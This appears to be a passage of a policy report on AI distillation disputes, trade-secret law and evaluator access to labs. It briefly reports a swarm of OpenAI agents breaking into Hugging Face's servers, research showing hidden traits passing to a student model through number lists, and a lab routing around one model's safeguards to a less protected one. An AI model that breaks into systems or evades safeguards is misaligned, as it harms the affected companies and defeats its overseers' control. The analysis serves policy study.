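Training a model on a stronger model's outputs transfers reasoning ability surprisingly well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger model, R1. The Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

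A student may need far fewer examples if the developer chooses them well. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 selected questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and its score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%. Training on 1,000 random questions raised the score only to 37%, while training on all 59,000 questions the researchers had collected raised it to 53%. The contest has 30 problems, so a gap of one or two means little, but the gain over the original model is hard to dismiss.

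A student model's ability limits what it can learn from a teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues found that students with up to three billion parameters often learned more from short explanations or weaker teachers than from the long reasoning of the best models. What a student learns also depends on its access to that reasoning. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, studied more than 60 Chinese papers on military uses of distillation and said that getting a model to give the right output is fairly easy, but that "teaching it the reasoning behind the answer is much harder", according to TechRadar.

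A copy can match the original on the skills its developer chose to copy and still be worse at everything else. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers worried instead that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

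Safety training is the most worrying thing a copy can lose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. This is presumably because some of them are filters outside the model, and because a copier asks for useful answers and so collects few refusals. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even if its training examples hardly mentioned them, since better general reasoning helps with almost any task. The copy's developer can add its own safeguards if it chooses to.

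A student model sometimes picks up traits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This happened only when the teacher and student had started from the same underlying model. A rival's student usually starts from a different one, so a careful lab can't count on copies inheriting its model's good character.

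### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1%. OpenAI also complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee on China that month, according to Just Security.

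The White House addressed the matter in a memorandum on 23 April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba, counting 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. According to Lawfare, the company complained in its letter that such copying turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

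In September, Anthropic named seven labs and gave figures for five. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so a daily average is a fairer comparison.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,600,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
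| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no counts for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. The exchanges in the table may not all have become training material. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. That would be a fraud on the customers, and it would also make the totals a poor guide to how much a student model learned.

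On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

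The accusers have better evidence that the copying happened than that it had the effects they claim. Anthropic traced the accounts through records that outsiders can't inspect, and it has a commercial interest in the result. But the company says others saw some of the same actors on their own systems, and three government agencies reached a similar conclusion about most of the same labs.

The advisory is weaker on two other points. It says the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory also says the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But several of the American models it lists for DeepSeek, including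 Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after V3, so they could have helped with later versions but not with V3 itself.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusations groundless on 24 April and urged Washington to choose exchange and cooperation. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property very seriously, according to TechRadar. Chen and Zhang (2026) gave a fuller defence in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Global Times, a state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used way to make models smaller and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian was hardly a neutral witness, since Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later.

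Labs commonly distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic and the American agencies both call the method legitimate. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. The agencies object to extraction on a huge scale in breach of the labs' terms of use, but breach of contract is not theft. Opening accounts under false identities or with stolen cards may well be a crime, regardless of how the account holder uses the answers.

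Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Elon Musk wrote on the day of Anthropic's February announcement that the company was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had used. The judge in that case had ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the settlement concerned the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded. The dispute over distillation is similar, because the complaint in both cases is less about learning from the material than about how it was obtained. The American labs' own record makes them less persuasive when they ask other countries to condemn copying, though it doesn't excuse the Chinese labs.

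American and Chinese developers also borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers who, like Cursor, have built products on Chinese open models. But using an open model under its licence does not take anything the owner wanted to keep to itself.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, forbade its researchers to copy rival models through distillation in 2023, according to *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a report by The Information. ByteDance had not always been so careful. OpenAI suspended its account that December after The Verge reported that it had used OpenAI's models to help develop its own, though ByteDance said it had removed that material from its training data around the middle of the year. Neither Anthropic's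 list nor the advisory's includes ByteDance. Several smaller Chinese labs that the Americans accused have since overtaken it, just as a player who cooperates alone in a prisoner's dilemma does worse than one who defects.

### How much of China's progress is copied?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

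Distillation plausibly contributed a lot to the catching up, since a thousand good examples noticeably improved a model in experiments and the accused labs collected millions of exchanges. ByteDance's slide also suggests this, although a company can fall behind for many reasons. But distillation requires a strong model to start from, and a lab that can build one already has considerable skill. DeepSeek's researchers also got their best small model by distilling their own model, R1. Distillation most likely explains a substantial part of the catching up, particularly in reasoning and coding, but nobody outside the labs can say how much.

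How much Chinese labs depend on distillation affects how much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown. If they depend mainly on distillation, a pause in new American releases would soon slow them down too, because they can't train on the answers of models that haven't been released. The American lead would then shrink less than advocates of racing fear. If they depend mainly on their own research, they would keep going and pass the Americans. An official who blames distillation for nearly all of China's progress therefore has a weaker case for saying that America must not slow down. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument somewhat, because a copied model can keep improving by trial and error after new American releases stop.

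TechRadar reports that distillation lets China get around export controls on chips, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part of the training. Anthropic argues instead that the controls matter all the more, because copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. Both can be true if distillation means a lab needs fewer chips but still needs some.

### What a shorter lead does to the race

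Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and earns 20 a month until a rival releases a copy and price competition eliminates the profit. The developer breaks even if the copy takes five months to appear. If it takes twelve months, the model earns 240, for a profit of 140. If it takes four months, the model earns only 80 and the developer loses 20.

The usual argument against copying is that it stops anyone from paying to develop the next model. But copying also reduces the reward for being first, which could make a race less dangerous. Suppose two equally good labs have almost finished a new model, and the first to release it gets all the revenue until a copy appears. If both labs finish their safety tests or both skip them, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one skips them, it has an 80% chance and the other has 20%. Skipping the tests costs a lab 40 in expected damage from accidents.

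Skipping the tests raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whatever its rival does. With a twelve-month lead, winning is worth 240, so the extra chance is worth 0.3 × 240 = 72, more than the 40 a lab loses by skipping. Both labs therefore skip the tests and can expect 80 each, although they would have got 120 each if both had finished them. With a four-month lead, the extra chance is worth only 24, so both finish their tests. Labs no longer gain by skipping when the lead is shorter than about 6.7 months. In this example, fast copying shortens the lead enough to deter skipping as a penalty would, but nobody has to enforce it.

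There are signs that having the best model is now worth less. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important tests at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because 98% of customers wouldn't pay 10 to 20 times more for a difference of one or two per cent. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

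The leading companies show little sign of easing off in response to copying. In November, nine months after Anthropic first complained publicly about copying, investors bought its shares at a price that suggests they still expect a large reward for staying ahead. A company whose lead keeps shrinking can also release its next model sooner, but copiers soon switch to the new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

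The example also assumes that the prize comes from sales. A lab that wants AI mainly to build better AI can use its best model internally, where competitors can't query it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public. Distillation therefore reduces the value of models on sale more than the value of the internal models that could give one lab or country a decisive lead. A price war over chatbots changes very little for a government that fears its rival's military.

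### Retaliation, secrecy and a shared enemy

The damage to trust between the US and China is easier to see. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms could face financial sanctions and a place on the US export blacklist, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. American diplomats received instructions to raise the matter with governments around the world. The two countries already mistrusted each other after many quarrels over technology, but distillation has given Washington a new grievance and specific companies to punish.

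Copying also makes labs more secretive. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes its answers less useful as training material but also gives honest users less information about how it reached a conclusion. The September advisory recommends that companies give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, but inform safety researchers of any change. SecureWorld points out, however, that copiers aren't easy to distinguish from legitimate heavy users or people running tests. An outside evaluator who asks a model thousands of systematic questions can look a lot like a rival trying to distil it.

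Keeping a model private protects it from copying even more reliably, but does more harm to cooperation. A lab that withholds its best model for this reason lengthens the monitoring lag that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even if the lab doesn't intend to cheat.

Among the companies that the Chinese labs copied, however, the threat has encouraged cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the safeguards were too good, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, which it judged less well protected. One lab's safeguards are much less useful if a copier can get the same skills from another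 lab. The three companies therefore share an interest in preventing copying, and they can pursue it without slowing down.

The evidence so far suggests that copying has harmed cooperation between the United States and China more than it has helped. The sanctions threats and secrecy are documented, while the idea that copying could calm the race by reducing the rewards of winning is still mostly theoretical. This could change if investors stop believing that a short lead is valuable.

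### Distillation in the US-China talks

Distillation has come up repeatedly when the US and Chinese governments meet. The White House issued its April memorandum a few weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing, and Axios expected it to add to tensions between the two countries. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. According to an American official, they also said they were open to acting against any conduct that was theft, but made no concrete commitments.

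Despite the advisory of 8 September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents during Xi's state visit later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, but the two presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. They spoke warmly of each other but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

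The two governments have made narrow agreements on safety despite the quarrel. But an agreement on the pace of development would require them to trust each other's companies, and each new accusation gives opponents another argument against it.

The Chengdu exchange left some room for a bargain about copying. China won't renounce distillation, and the United States has no good reason to ask it to, since American labs use it every day. But both governments could condemn the use of false identities and stolen payment cards without giving up distillation. China has not yet said which of the acts described by Anthropic and the agencies it would consider theft.

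## Can courts deter the theft of trade secrets between AI firms?

An engineer who leaves for a rival can take things that no competitor could learn by querying a model, such as source code, chip designs and records of failed experiments. Her former employer can sue, but the threat of a lawsuit deters theft only if the employer is likely enough to discover and prove it.

### What the owner must prove

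The main American law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must show that the information qualifies as a trade secret. Model weights and training methods comfortably qualify, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means, as Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy.

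Trade secret theft is hard to prove when staff change employers, because they are allowed to take their general skills with them but not their old employer's secrets. An engineer can use what she has learned about keeping thousands of chips working together, but she can't take a file listing the exact mix of data used to train her old lab's latest model. Reciting that list from memory can also break the law. It is less clear how she may use her knowledge of which expensive experiments failed. If she steers her new colleagues away from repeating one, she may save them months of work, and her old employer will probably never find out.

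In many places, employers reduce this risk with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most of these clauses. Its courts also reject the argument that a person in a similar new job will inevitably disclose the old employer's secrets. The federal Act doesn't let a judge bar someone from a job merely because of what she knows. A California lab therefore usually has to wait for evidence of a specific theft.

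### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco, separately from Musk's own suit over OpenAI's mission. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025), xAI alleged that OpenAI hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get its secrets, and offered two engineers a lot of money to steal source code as they left.

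Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it hadn't alleged facts indicating that OpenAI induced them to steal secrets or that they used stolen secrets after they joined OpenAI.

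xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated properly before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI filed an amended complaint in March, and on 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time without a chance to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found the new allegations concerned "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking the engineer Xuechen Li about past projects and working out where he would fit best. She reasoned that treating these as encouragement to steal could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed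 anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Lin did not have to decide whether anyone had stolen anything, and her ruling may not be final. xAI has appealed, arguing that she set "an impossibly high bar" and showed bad actors how to avoid liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

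xAI has a point. Most of the evidence of what a rival asked for, or did with the answers, is inside the rival, and a plaintiff usually can't demand those records until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. But if eight departures were enough to open a competitor's files, a lab could sue to find out what its competitor was doing, or to frighten its own staff into staying. Lin's rule protects honest hiring at the price of letting some thefts go unpunished.

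Even if the case had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. Stolen source code may leave matching lines in the thief's own code, but the only trace of a stolen training recipe may be a better model, and the rival can say that it found the recipe by itself.

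### The case against Xuechen Li

xAI had already sued Li in a separate case. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law and committing fraud. xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, quit three days later and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The lawsuit and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, heise online's *AI secrets* reported.

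Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, has pointed out that Li may help the prosecutors if he answers xAI's questions, but if he stays silent, xAI could ask the court to infer that his answers would have hurt him. She also thinks a successful prosecution could help xAI's case against OpenAI, if xAI can keep that case going. The argument would then be mainly about what OpenAI knew and when, rather than whether there was a theft.

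### Waymo and Uber

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in February 2017. The engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving project in January 2016. He founded Otto, which Uber bought that year. Waymo became suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied it in on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. It also emerged that investigators examining Otto before the purchase had told Uber that Levandowski still had Google files. Waymo could therefore connect its rival itself to the files, which xAI failed to do.

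Within three months, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors in dispute. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential technology, but didn't admit to having used any.

Alsup had also referred the matter to federal prosecutors. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

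### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, during this time he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

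Ding's lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that the documents didn't meet the definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A prosecutor said that Ding "wanted more from his career than his own knowledge or skill could provide" (quoted by Poritz, 2026, in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*).

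In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but kept the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that his conduct would. Chhabria found only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

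Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By contrast, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of stealing missile-detection technology got 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced*. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to the likely sentence. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

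### How large is the expected penalty?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen secret is worth 100 to the firm that receives it. The owner has a 50% chance of detecting the theft, and then a 20% chance of proving it in court and winning damages of 300. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 300 = 30, which is less than the secret is worth, so a firm that cared only about money would take it.

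| Change | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Detection becomes certain | 60 |
| Damages double to 600 | 60 |
| Chance of proof rises to 70% | 105 |
| Detection rises to 80% and proof to 50% | 120 |

Better detection alone can't deter the firm, because the owner would still lose four out of five cases. To deter it through higher damages alone, a court would have to award more than 1,000, which it probably couldn't do. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can add up to twice the ordinary damages if the theft was wilful and malicious, so an owner who lost 100 could receive at most 300. With that limit, theft becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of proof exceeds one-third. If the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of proof must exceed two-thirds. Records of who opened and copied which files help owners both detect theft and prove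 it.

The penalty may also come too late. Chhabria sentenced Ding more than four years after the copying began, while Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a firm sees an even chance that the race will end before it has to pay, and that damages won't matter to the winner, the expected penalty falls from 30 to 15. An early order like the one against Uber could deter theft better than a large award years later, because it takes away some of the advantage while the race is still on.

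Suppose the engineer gets only 5 of the 100, but would lose 60 in savings, career and freedom if a court found against him. The same 10% chance of detection and proof gives him an expected penalty of 6, so stealing isn't worth it for him. The firm could offer him more, but evidence of such an offer is what xAI needed and didn't have. Courts therefore probably do more to stop firms from asking for secrets than to stop them from benefiting from the secrets new employees bring.

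### When the secret crosses a border

An American court can rule against a foreign company but may be unable to get its documents or collect damages. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers conduct abroad if someone did part of it in the United States. In 2020, a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired its engineers in Malaysia. A judge later reduced the award, but an appeals court agreed in 2024 that the Act could cover Hytera's sales outside the United States. Hytera had business in America to lose. A start-up that operates only in China has much less at risk there, and Chinese law restricts companies from handing data to foreign courts without official approval.

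Criminal charges are useful only if the police can arrest the suspect. They caught Ding because he was still in California. If he had been in China, the United States would have had no extradition treaty to use to bring him back.

Sanctions don't require an arrest or a trial. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in "or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That standard is much easier to meet than the one xAI failed to meet. The Treasury notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), freezes the MiraclePlus funds'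 property under American jurisdiction and bans almost all transactions with them except importing goods.

Investors who want to use dollars now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. But the sanctions punished companies before they could answer the accusation in court. China's commerce ministry called the act "egregious", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

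Export controls don't require proof of theft. A person who sends controlled chips or technical data abroad without a licence breaks the law even if the owner agreed to it. Enforcement has been most active against hardware exports, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which notes that Super Micro's co-founder faces charges over server exports to China. Model weights are harder to control because an employee can send them over the internet, with no physical shipment for officials to inspect. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the most advanced closed weights to many countries, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May.

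### Should rivals want their staff to move?

When staff move freely between firms, they spread knowledge that is hard to write down. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where engineers changed jobs less often. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan's inventors changed employers less often after the state began enforcing the clauses in 1985, apparently by accident.

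Safety knowledge travels in the same way. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic in 2024 to continue that work. People who have worked at several labs also know which rivals' promises to believe, which could make cooperation easier in a stag hunt. But the movement of staff doesn't always make labs friendlier. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies are now among each other's fiercest competitors.

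Employees moving between labs also make it harder to race in secret. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden project, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaving for a rival in any month. The chance that at least one leaves in a given month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the lab tells only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, and the average wait for the first departure rises from about five weeks to five and a half months. These waits are the shortest likely delays before a rival learns of the project, because a former employee may keep her promise of secrecy. By limiting how many people know about a project, splitting work into closed compartments could lengthen the monitoring lag that makes pacing hard to sustain.

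Labs have good reasons to limit what their own employees can see. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss new models and algorithms, partly out of fear of foreign spies. Trade secret law also encourages companies to restrict access among staff, because the owner of a secret must show that it took reasonable steps to protect it. These restrictions may prevent safety researchers from seeing what the people training the next model are doing.

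Non-compete clauses would reduce the need to compartmentalize research, since a lab worries less about staff who can't go straight to a competitor. In Britain, where courts enforce reasonable clauses, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers out of rival labs for up to a year. But these clauses also delay researchers who would take safety methods to their new employers. American labs can't just agree not to recruit from one another, either. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle employees' claims that the companies had made such agreements to hold down pay.

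## Can rivals verify and share safety work without giving away their secrets?

A lab that restricts what its own researchers can see will hesitate to open its files to an outsider. But an agreement between rivals is unlikely to last without evidence that each is keeping it, and that evidence has to arrive quickly because slow monitoring makes pacing fragile. The best evidence includes a lab's training records, its use of computing power and the scores of its unreleased models, which are also what a rival would most like to steal.

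### The price of an inspection

Suppose a firm gains 40 if it can be sure that it and its rival are both holding back, but would lose 300 if its secrets leaked. If an inspection carries a 10% risk of a leak, the expected loss is 30, less than the 40 it gains, so the firm accepts the inspection. At a 20% risk, the expected loss is 60, so the firm refuses. The break-even risk is 40/300, or about 13%.

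A firm that would lose more from a leak will accept less risk of one. If the leader would lose 500 and its follower 120, the leader accepts a risk of up to 8% and the follower up to 33%. An agreement needs both firms, so its inspections have to keep the risk within the leader's limit.

The firms could show inspectors only summaries. The firm might then lose 100 from a leak instead of 300, so even a 20% risk would mean an expected loss of only 20. But the firm would also have to rely on summaries of its rival's work. If these are so unconvincing that the agreement is worth only 15 to the firm, it refuses again.

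### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, inspected an AI lab in unusual depth, but most of the best evidence stayed secret. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, along with forecasts of a future model's performance.

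METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers.

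A rival deciding whether to slow down might accept this, since it needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping an agreement, not how Anthropic trains its models. But the rival would have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR appears to do more than repeat what a company tells it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report using non-public material, and had agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

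On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can protect it.

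Byrne has a point, since a committee of MPs isn't a competitor. But every extra reader adds some risk. If each reader independently has a 1.5% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is 12.7% with nine readers and 14% with ten. The firm in the example would accept nine readers but not ten.

Auditors can also be hacked, and one that held several labs' secrets would be a more attractive target than any one of those labs. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

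### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers was over what employees may tell an evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

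OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

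Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, partly because the evidence would itself be sensitive. If OpenAI is right, employees who deal with evaluators are a real source of leaks; if the researchers are right, the company punished people for making an inspection work. Either way, their former colleagues have a reason to tell evaluators less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Labs could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with evaluators on what staff may discuss, and by protecting anyone who keeps to the agreement.

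### How earlier rivals guarded their secrets

Governments have worked with rivals on sensitive technology before, usually by choosing something they could share without handing over the most dangerous part.

| Arrangement | What the partners shared | What they kept back | Who checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT satellite network | Satellite links, ground-station know-how, profits | Rocket technology | INTELSAT, which tested ground stations | 1964 to 2001, then a private company |
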